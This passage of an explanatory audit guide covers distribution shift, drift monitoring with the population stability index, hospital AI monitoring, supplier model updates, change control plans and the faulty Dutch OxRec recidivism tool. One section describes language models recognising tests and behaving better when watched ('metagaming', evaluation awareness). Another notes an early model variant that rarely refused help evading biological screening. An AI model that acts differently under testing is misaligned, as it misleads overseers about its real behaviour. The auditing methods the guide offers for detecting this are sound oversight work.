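| Predicting star ratings from reviews | From the average to reviewers near the bottom of the range | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Spotting toxic comments | From the average to the worst-served demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

The table covers datasets chosen because performance fell, and leaves out others in which a real shift did little harm. It therefore shows how much harm a shift can do, but not how much it usually does. The tumour-slide result uses the simpler comparison, between slides from the training hospitals and slides from the new one, so it can't rule out that the new hospital's slides were harder.

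WILDS also tested three training methods designed to make models more robust. Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the worst results, raised the worst-group score for toxic comments from 56.0% to 70.0%. On most of the other datasets, these methods did no better than ordinary training, and sometimes much worse. If a developer reports using "robust training", the auditor should ask for results from sites that were not in the training data.

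#### Whether the familiar score predicts the new one

An auditor could skip many of these tests if accuracy on familiar data reliably predicted accuracy on new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues examined this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), using more than 3,000 models. They trained each model on one dataset, then plotted its accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. For several kinds of image, the points lay almost exactly on a line after the accuracies were rescaled. Across 162 models that classified land use from satellite pictures, accuracy on familiar pictures accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on later ones. The models still lost accuracy on the new data, but those that were most accurate on familiar data were generally also the most accurate on new data.

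The tumour slides were an exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each kind of model's accuracy over ten training runs. A hospital could not have used the scores from familiar hospitals to choose between those models.

Such failures may occur because a model relies on a cue that happens to match the answer in its training data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) isolates this effect in a simulation where each object's shape determined the right answer. With colour set to agree with the answer in 98% of training cases and reversed in the new data, a standard model approached 99% accuracy in training but fell to 14% on the new data. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both.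 The complete reversal makes this a worst case, but it shows that a model can score higher in training and still do worse when conditions change. For the lender, the equivalent of colour might be a postcode that identified good borrowers only because a large employer was located there.

Training on more varied examples helps, but it can reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested a Llama model and a Qwen model that interpret pictures and text. As researchers trained them on more kinds of misleading cue, the models improved on kinds they had not seen but became less accurate on ordinary pictures without such cues. A supplier could report the gain in robustness and leave out the loss on everyday cases.

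The mix of subjects can also change, even if the training data covered all of them. In *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), a study of fake-news detectors, one detector averaged 88.65% accuracy across nine subject areas of a Chinese dataset, with 97.37% on military stories and 75.00% on science. If a website used this detector during an epidemic, when scientific rumours multiply, its overall accuracy would move closer to the science figure. Two other detectors had nearly the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but differed by 2.7 points in their worst areas.

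Researchers have studied distribution shift more in images and text than in the tabular data that lenders use. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted that tabular data had received little attention, although organisations use it for credit scoring and medical diagnosis. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024) used 7,650 pairs of places from three real datasets to study changes in the relation between inputs and outcome. It explains that when this relation changes, the original data may reveal little about the new setting. A lender moving into a new region therefore needs some outcomes from that region.

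### Watching for drift

A lender that waits for defaults waits a year, so in the meantime it watches the applicants. According to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, the most widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI). Analysts sort people into bands and compare each band's share now (actual) with its share when the developers built the model (expected):

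PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected),

where Σ means adding up the results for all bands and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender bands its borrowers by how much of their income goes on debts:

| Share of income spent on debts | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 20% | 50% | 30% | (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.102 |
| 20% to 40% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
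| Over 40% | 20% | 40% | (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. The share of heavily indebted borrowers has doubled, but the index is 0.24, just under the threshold for a substantial change.

Other measures give a different impression of the same data. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest an overlap statistic, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. Here it is 30% + 30% + 20% = 80%, so a fifth of borrowers have moved to other bands. A committee can understand that result without knowing logarithms. They also propose a weighted average of effect sizes, which is 0.3 here, three times the level they consider practically significant.

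The usual limits also ignore the number of people and bands. With ten equal bands and only 100 applicants, chance alone would push the index above about 0.17 one month in twenty. With very large samples, strict statistical tests can flag changes that no lender would care about. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change when the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single small band can dominate the index and cause a false alarm. A band that grows from 1% to 8% of applicants contributes 0.146. If a band was empty at one of the two dates, the index is infinite.

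A monitoring alarm shows that the numbers have changed but not why. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new credit provider that checks everyone's credit history for a marketing campaign. A model that counts recent credit checks would rate all those people as riskier, though nothing about them had changed. Two real changes can also cancel out, so the average predicted risk stays level even though the borrowers are very different. The lender should therefore monitor each important input as well as the average.

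#### The change that the index cannot detect

The index uses only the shares of people in each band, so it stays at zero if the bands keep their sizes and the people in them start to default more often. This table compares two changes to the lender's business:

| | When built | New mix of borrowers | Higher interest rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shares with low, medium and high debts | 50%, 30%, 20% | 30%, 30%, 40% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
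| Default rates in those bands | 4%, 8%, 18% | 4%, 8%, 18% | 4%, 12%, 30% |
| Overall default rate | 8.0% | 10.8% | 11.6% |
| PSI | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The new mix of borrowers nearly triggers the alarm, but a model that accounts for debts would predict most of the extra defaults. Higher interest rates do more damage, and the model underestimates the risk, but the index does not change.

The lender can detect the second problem only from loan outcomes. If interest rates rose in September 2025, it would issue another year of loans using the old predictions before it had complete results for that month's loans. It can look for signs sooner by comparing loans at the same age. Suppose 2% of borrowers used to miss a payment in their first three months. Among 3,000 loans issued in September, that would be 60 people, and chance would rarely take the number above 75. If 90 had missed a payment by the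 end of December, the lender would have a warning nine months early, though not proof that those borrowers would default.

Researchers have also tried to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without knowing the outcomes, for example from the model's confidence or the agreement between several models. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed when groups in the data differed by a strong misleading cue. On groups without such cues, five methods ranked models' accuracy fairly well, with average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between the predicted and true order. These estimates may be useful as an extra signal, but they are least reliable when misleading cues are present, which is the situation auditors most want to know about.

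### Monitoring in hospitals

An update to a medical scanner's software can alter its images even when the patients and the disease stay the same. *The impact of updated imaging software*, a study at several hospitals, examined models that diagnose breast cancer from ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness. Some generalised adequately to the updated software, but others did so poorly. A hospital therefore needs to know about changes to its equipment as well as to its AI, and the two are often recorded in different logs.

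Many hospitals have no lasting system for finding such problems, according to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, which recommends named owners and "stop rules" for withdrawing a model. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive, relying on staff feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track drift while hospitals check whether staff can use the product safely, but each may need data held in the other's systems. An auditor should ask both organisations who watches for drift, because each may believe that the other does.

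*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes how a hospital platform collects this evidence routinely. A new model first runs in silent mode, with its results hidden from clinicians. The platform then logs the input, output, time, model version and clinician's response for every case, and tracks performance by age, sex and other characteristics. The lender could copy this cheaply by running a new version alongside the old one for three months and saving the predictions from both.

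Monitoring is harder when AI reports "normal" chest X-rays without a radiologist, because the hospital can no longer find errors in its usual way, by comparing radiologists' reports. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample. The sample has to be large because, by the rule of three, an error rate of 1% would still be plausible after 300 X-rays without a mistake.

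*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that formal tests, rather than subjective judgement, should determine when someone must intervene. That would make it harder for a hospital to dismiss a month of poor results. But a test only detects a decline in performance, and staff still have to find the cause. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of the field, treats finding the cause as a separate step between detection and correction. For example, if a faulty scanner setting is distorting the images, retraining the model on them would be the wrong fix.

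### When the supplier changes the model

When a company uses a language model over the internet, the supplier can cause a shift by changing the model behind the same product name. Unless the contract requires notice, the customer may find out only from strange results. Even announced changes come quickly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on an update to two other models, on 7 October. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. An audit that began when the GPT-6 Astra card appeared could easily have finished after the GPT-6.2 card came out.

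Suppose the lender uses a language model to read income from bank statements, and that it read 475 of 500 test statements correctly. The lender can run the same statements every week. If the model now gets 460 right, its accuracy has fallen from 95% to 92%, but the confidence intervals overlap. Comparing the answers statement by statement gives a clearer result. If 20 statements went from right to wrong and only five from wrong to right, chance would produce a split that uneven about 0.4% of the time. Language models can give different answers on different days without any update, so the lender should first run the set several times to measure how much the answers normally vary.

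Where the supplier allows it, the customer should choose a fixed version of the model and save its identifier with every output. Otherwise nobody can tell later which version produced a particular output.

A governance record that gives only a model's version number may not show which variant was tested. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

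Customers cause shifts too. If the lender adds a line to its prompt telling the model to ignore transfers between a person's own accounts, the model will calculate lower incomes for some applicants. If the lender lets the model search the web or send emails, the model can make mistakes that were impossible during the original tests. These changes may take an employee five minutes, so they are easy to leave out of the change log. The lender should rerun its 500 statements whenever it changes the prompt, and write new tests when it adds a tool, since the old tests don't cover it.

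### When a model recognises a test

The lender's default model only calculates a risk from numbers, so it cannot tell a test loan from a real one. A language model can sometimes recognise a test from details such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. If it then behaves better than usual, this difference between testing and real use makes the supplier's model look better than it is.

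OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it is working on. OpenAI says this is harmless in itself but is a prerequisite for getting around monitoring. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reports on evaluation awareness, or signs that a model recognises it is being tested. These signs make a good score on a simulated task hard to interpret, because the model may behave well in general or may have recognised the simulation, and readers can't tell which from the average score.

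An auditor can ask for test results to be split by whether the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Suppose a model misbehaved in 20 of 1,000 runs, or 2%. It mentioned a possible test in 600 runs and misbehaved in none of them, so all 20 cases came from the other 400, a rate of 5%. The higher figure is probably the better guide to real use, though the two groups may also have contained different tasks. The method fails if a model recognises a test without saying so in its reasoning, and OpenAI warns that metagaming, which includes reasoning about being tested, may not remain legible as training continues.

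Tests built from real work are harder for a model to recognise as tests. The supplier can replay past tasks, with customers' permission and without their personal details, and compare the model's behaviour with what its monitors record in live use. A higher rate of misconduct in live use than in the replays would suggest that the tests are too easy to spot. Six days after publishing its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Because cards can be revised in this way, auditors have reason to save a dated copy of any card they rely on.

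### Planned updates or a fresh review

When monitoring shows a decline in performance, someone has to change the model, and the change can introduce new faults. An organisation can review each new version from the beginning, or agree in advance which changes the developers may make and which tests a new version must pass.

The US Food and Drug Administration allows the second approach for medical devices, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. PACS-AI's labels, which include a version number and criteria for updates, are the kind of record these plans require.

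A plan for the lender could read:

> Developers may retrain the model every six months on newer loans, using the same input fields. The new version must catch at least 78% of defaults and wrongly flag no more than 16% of good borrowers on the most recent loans with complete outcomes. It must also do no worse than version 2 for applicants with short credit histories. If it fails any test, the lender keeps the current version.

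New types of customer, a new data supplier or a new purpose would fall outside this plan and need a fresh review.

The main argument for planning is speed. If a full review takes three months, the lender spends those months with a model it knows is out of date, and its staff may put off useful updates to avoid the paperwork. The argument for a fresh review is that a plan covers only the changes someone foresaw, and the developers usually run the tests themselves. A validator who sees the whole model again may notice a problem no one thought to test for.

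Small changes can also add up. If the plan let each version catch one percentage point fewer defaults than the last, six updates could take sensitivity from 80% to 74% without breaching the limit. The limits should therefore be measured against the version the committee approved. Developers should also keep the old test loans, because a model can get worse at judging the old kind of borrower as it learns about new ones. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate medical devices that change repeatedly, and considers both what a model learns and what it retains.

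Fixed limits will become more important as software takes over model repairs. *ReclAIm* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that monitor medical imaging models and correct them when performance declines. Because no person decides on each correction, the plan is the main place to set limits on what the agents may do.

For the default model, the lender can combine the two approaches, with fixed tests at every update and a full review each year or whenever a change falls outside the plan. It has less choice with a bought language model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after the card for GPT-6.1 Terra. At that pace, a customer that insisted on a three-month review would be several versions behind. Staying on an old version is reasonable as long as the supplier keeps it available, so the lender's contract should require the supplier to give enough notice before withdrawing a version for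 the lender to test the replacement.

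## The four questions put to one model: OxRec in the Dutch probation service

The Dutch probation service used a real model that had some of the same problems as the invented lender's. From 2018 to early 2026, its staff used a statistical tool called OxRec to estimate how likely a suspect or offender was to commit another crime. Although researchers had published the tool's formulas, test results and limitations, the service's software got the calculation wrong for about seven years before government inspectors noticed.

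OxRec is short for Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. Fazel, Chang and colleagues built it from Swedish records, as they explain in *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison* (2016). Each detail about a person, such as age, sex, past violence or drug use, has a weight. The tool adds up the weights and converts the total into the probability that the person will reoffend within one or two years. It predicts violent crime and crime of any kind separately. The Dutch version also assigns a category. For crime of any kind, a risk below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium, and above 50% is high.

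*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"; Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), a report by the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate, is the main source on how the service used OxRec. In 2023 and 2024, staff at the service's three organisations ran OxRec more than 43,500 times a year. They had to use it for everyone they assessed, and the software copied the result into their advice to prosecutors and courts. The inspectors found references to OxRec in 97 published court judgments.

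### Whose data it was, and who answered for the tool

The origin of the data is well documented. Fazel and colleagues linked Swedish national registers of crime, health and income, with approval from an ethics committee. For a later Dutch study, the justice ministry's research centre, Statistics Netherlands and the probation service approved the use of anonymised records. An auditor would still ask whether approval for research also covered a tool for judging individuals. This is a smaller concern than the lender's contract, because nobody with rights over the data is known to have objected.

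The inspectorate found that no single person or body was responsible for using and maintaining OxRec. Knowledge about algorithms was scattered across the three organisations, whose directors made decisions based on ad hoc advice. Nobody had the job of retesting the tool or checking the software.

Privacy law required an assessment of the risks of profiling people with OxRec. The probation service had assessed its advisory process as a whole, but that document did not mention algorithms.

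The service had also done nothing to prepare for the EU's AI Act. It believed that OxRec was not AI because the tool does not keep learning once in use. The inspectorate replied that a system can count as AI under the Act without continuous learning, and classed OxRec as a high-risk system that must meet most of the Act's requirements from August 2030. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree about continuous learning but see some room for doubt about whether OxRec is AI. People chose its variables and structure, and the computer only estimated the weights, as in much traditional statistics. Whether OxRec counts as AI affects which documents the service will have to keep, but the service needed an owner for the tool either way.

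### Which populations stood behind the accuracy figures

The Swedish study covered 47,326 people released from prison between 2001 and 2009. The researchers used 37,100 of them to build the model and tested it on the remaining 10,226, who came from other parts of the country. Before the Dutch service adopted the tool, it asked the developers to test it on Dutch data. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) reports results for released prisoners and for "non-prisoners", people with previous convictions whom the service had assessed for probation.

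| | Swedish prisoners | Dutch prisoners | Dutch non-prisoners |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People in the test | 10,226 | 9,072 | 6,329 |
| Reoffended within two years, any crime | 59% | 44% | 28% |
| Reoffended within two years, violent crime | 21% | 16% | 11% |
| AUC for violent crime within two years | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people by risk, was clearly lower in the Netherlands. The inspectorate called the Dutch result "limited". Fazel and colleagues called it moderate and pointed out that rival tools had often done worse outside the studies that produced them, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.67 in the examples they cite. Both descriptions are fair, because OxRec may have been as good as the alternatives but made many mistakes about individuals. Of the Dutch prisoners it rated as high risk for any crime, 60% reoffended within two years. Half of all the Dutch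 prisoners who reoffended had a lower rating.

An auditor reading the study could find two gaps in the Dutch figures. The researchers adjusted the formulas to fit these 15,401 people and then checked the fit on the same people, so close agreement between predicted and actual reoffending was to be expected. They also gave no separate results for suspects awaiting trial, although the service later used the tool for them.

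A third gap is not visible in the study at all. The figures describe the published formulas, but the service's software calculated something else.

### Which weaknesses were on record

In 2016 OxRec's developers, Fazel and colleagues, warned that the tool had low accuracy for individuals and did not justify preventive detention. They expected accuracy to fall in prison populations that differed more from Sweden's. They also advised against using it for forensic psychiatric patients and said its use might need to be restricted for juveniles, minority groups and some types of offender.

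The Dutch study added that OxRec gives a snapshot of risk at the time of release and "cannot be used to monitor risk in the community". Yet the service used it both to advise courts and to supervise people in the community. Staff may not have used it to track changes in risk, but an auditor who compared the study with the service's instructions would have had good reason to ask whether they did.

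In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could act as a substitute for ethnicity, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The service answered that the tool did not ask about ethnicity, and that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. But so small an effect weakens the service's case, because the Dutch human rights institute's standards allow an organisation to use such a variable only if it substantially improves the predictions, among other conditions. The inspectorate found that the service had never compared OxRec's performance with and without the neighbourhood score or income, another likely substitute for ethnicity. The service had taken no steps to measure or prevent discrimination in the five years after the warning.

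### What changed between Sweden and the Netherlands

More Dutch than Swedish prisoners had a previous conviction for violence (67% against 53%) and more used drugs (30% against 23%), but fewer reoffended. The original formulas therefore greatly overestimated the Dutch prisoners' risk. The researchers corrected this by changing the baseline risk and multiplying each person's total weight by a single number, with different values for prisoners and non-prisoners.

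This recalibration was necessary, and its direction would have been hard to guess. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested OxRec in England in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* and found that the unadjusted tool underestimated the risk. But recalibration could not correct the relative weight of each factor. If drug use mattered more relative to age or income in the Netherlands than in Sweden, the Dutch version would still weigh it as the Swedish one did.

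The meaning of the inputs changed too, because the Dutch and Swedish definitions differed for 11 of the 13 variables. In Sweden, being employed meant at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch service also counted voluntary work and looking after children, so OxRec gave parents at home a weight calculated for paid workers.

Two of the original variables were missing from the Dutch version. It gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners who had one. This avoided treating people differently by origin. The researchers also had no Dutch data on severe mental disorders such as psychosis, so they set that variable to "absent" for everyone. They reasoned that such disorders were rare and that recalibration would absorb the effect. This is reasonable when estimating how many people in a large group will reoffend, but the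 inspectorate pointed out that it makes the estimate too low for an individual with psychosis. It said the developers should have recalculated all the weights after removing the variables, because each weight depends on the others.

The mismatch worsened over time. By 2025 the Swedish data were 16 to 24 years old, and the probation service had not retested the tool since adopting it, despite having collected seven years of new data of its own.

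### What was wrong with the software

The inspectors found three faults in the code, all present since 2018. The most serious was that the software swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners.

The published formula for any crime within two years is

risk = 1 − S^exp(b × (W − 0.039)),

where W is the sum of a person's weights and 0.039 is the adjustment for the missing migration variable. S sets the baseline and b is the multiplier from the recalibration. For prisoners S is 0.4450 and b is 0.8604, while for non-prisoners they are 0.5612 and 0.7741. Suppose the weights add up to zero under either formula:

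| | Published formula | Service's software |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prisoner held for a year | 54% (high) | 43% (medium) |
| Non-prisoner | 43% (medium) | 54% (high) |

The software also classified anyone held for less than six months as a non-prisoner. The swap cancelled out this error by giving them the prisoners' formula, which was the right one for them. Repairing only the swap would have wrongly lowered the estimate for a short-term prisoner in this example from 54% to 43%. Short-term prisoners made up 76% of the prisoners in the Dutch study.

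The remaining fault was in the formula for any crime, where the code had a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of 0.571. For a prisoner whose other weights add up to zero, this lowers the estimate from about 72% to 70%. The error is minor compared with the swap, but it affected every assessment of someone with a drug problem.

### What the 21% error figure measures

The full report by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid does not support either of two published descriptions of how often the system was wrong. News reports, such as DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), said it was wrong about 20% of the time. The inspectorate's press release (2026) put the figure at about a quarter of the probation service's recommendations.

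The inspectors did not recalculate real cases. They generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did it. The intended version included the two missing variables. They then counted how often the risk category differed:

| | Any crime | Violent crime |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
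| Service's category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Service's category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The 21% is therefore the share of possible combinations that landed in the wrong category for any crime. It is not the share of people the service misjudged, because some combinations are common and others hardly ever occur. The comparison also doesn't measure whether people reoffended, so a perfectly programmed OxRec would score 100% and still be wrong about many of them.

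For any crime, the software underestimated the risk in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average. When it overestimated the risk, it did so by 6.2 points on average. These figures are the basis for reports that the service mostly judged people less dangerous than they were.

The balance may have been different among real people, or even reversed. Three of the tool's four bands for time in prison start at six months or later, so long stays have a large influence when every combination counts once. In the Dutch study, only 1,962 people were known to have been held for that long. The swap would have lowered their estimates but raised those of 6,329 non-prisoners, more than three times as many. The other faults pushed some estimates down, and the service's present caseload may differ from that of 2011 and 2012, so only recalculating actual cases could settle the question.

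### What reading would have revealed, and what needed recalculation

| Fault | How an auditor could have found it |
|---|---|
| Weights from old Swedish data | Reading the two studies |
| Severe mental disorders ignored | Reading the methods of the Dutch study |
| Changed definitions | Comparing the definitions in the two studies |
| No owner, retesting or privacy assessment | Asking for the name and the documents |
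| Swapped formulas | Recalculating a non-prisoner's or long-term prisoner's result |
| Wrong weight for drug problems | Recalculating the result of someone with a drug problem |
| Short-term prisoners treated as non-prisoners | Reading the code |

An auditor with the published studies and a few hours could have found everything in the first four rows. The auditor would not have found the faults in the code, because the studies contained the right formulas and a reader would naturally have assumed that the service used them.

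Recalculating a single well-chosen case would have exposed the swap. The auditor needed only the person's answers, the published weights and formulas, and a spreadsheet. But an auditor who picked three prisoners at random would have had a 47% chance of getting only short-term prisoners, whose results used the right formula. Taking a few cases from each group, including some people with drug problems, would have been better.

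Even then, recalculation would not have revealed the fault affecting short-term prisoners, because the swap hid it. The inspectors found it by examining the code. After any repair, an auditor should therefore recalculate both the cases that were correct before and those that were wrong.

The service might also have detected the swap from its own statistics. In the Dutch study, very few non-prisoners had a risk above 50%. If the service had counted the non-prisoners it rated as high risk, it would probably have found far more than the study led it to expect. Its staff could not easily notice the swap, because the software showed them the result but not the weights used to calculate it.

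### The developers' and the service's defence

Seena Fazel, who led both studies, told NL Times (2026) that the flawed predictions came from how the tool was built into the local system, and that the original developers were not involved. That is a good defence against the three coding faults, since the published formulas were correct. But on the website of the European probation network CEP, the service had earlier described integrating a Dutch OxRec "in cooperation with the University of Oxford". That cooperation may not have included checking the code, but an auditor would want to know who had agreed to check it.

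Fazel also rejected the claim that the tool relies on old Swedish data, because his team had revised it for the Netherlands. He was only partly right, since the baseline and multiplier come from Dutch data but the weights for individual details still come from Swedish data. The developers also treated severe mental disorders as absent in their own study, so the service was not solely responsible for that decision.

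The service's main defence is that OxRec never decided anything. Staff first formed their own judgement from a structured questionnaire, then used the tool as a "mirror" to check it, and could depart from its result if they gave reasons. There is a sound argument for using the tool this way, because unaided judgements about reoffending are often inconsistent, and research cited by the service suggests that combining them with a statistical tool can improve advice.

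It is less clear how independent those judgements were in practice. Staff reached the same category as OxRec in 78% of cases, but this could mean that they followed the tool or that they would have agreed with it anyway. A training podcast compared staff's own judgement to tossing a coin, and the software showed them OxRec's result immediately before they entered their own. Some of the five staff whom the inspectors interviewed said the tool counted as much as their own assessment and could decide doubtful cases. An earlier university study found that the tool was not decisive for judgements about reoffending in general but was the strongest influence on those about violence.

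DutchNews.nl reports that the service's director, Jessica Westerik, thought it very unlikely that errors had led to early releases or longer sentences, but could not rule it out. Neither she nor her critics can prove whether they did. The inspectorate did not study the effect on advice or sentences, and the government's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), says nobody can now reconstruct what staff would have advised if they had seen the right result.

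### What happened to the tool

The inspectors told the service's directors about their first findings in July 2025. They considered it logical to suspend OxRec if the service could not repair it quickly, but the service warned that a suspension would seriously disrupt its work. The service repaired the swap that autumn and stopped using the tool on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, staff would have run OxRec about 25,000 more times between the July briefing and the pause.

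The ministry's letter to parliament mentions "some adjustments" to the software but specifies only the repair of the swap. An auditor would want to know whether the service corrected the treatment of short-term prisoners at the same time, because otherwise these prisoners' estimates would have become too low for the last few months.

Staff now assess the risk of reoffending without OxRec, with checks such as a second person reviewing the advice. The service accepted all the inspectorate's recommendations and promised to verify all the software before using the tool again. It also commissioned the missing privacy assessment and agreed to examine whether the neighbourhood and income variables discriminate. According to its entry in the government's public register of algorithms, on Overheid.nl, the service is repeating the Dutch validation. The ministry still intends to bring OxRec back once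 the improvements are made, and told parliament to expect an update in autumn 2026.
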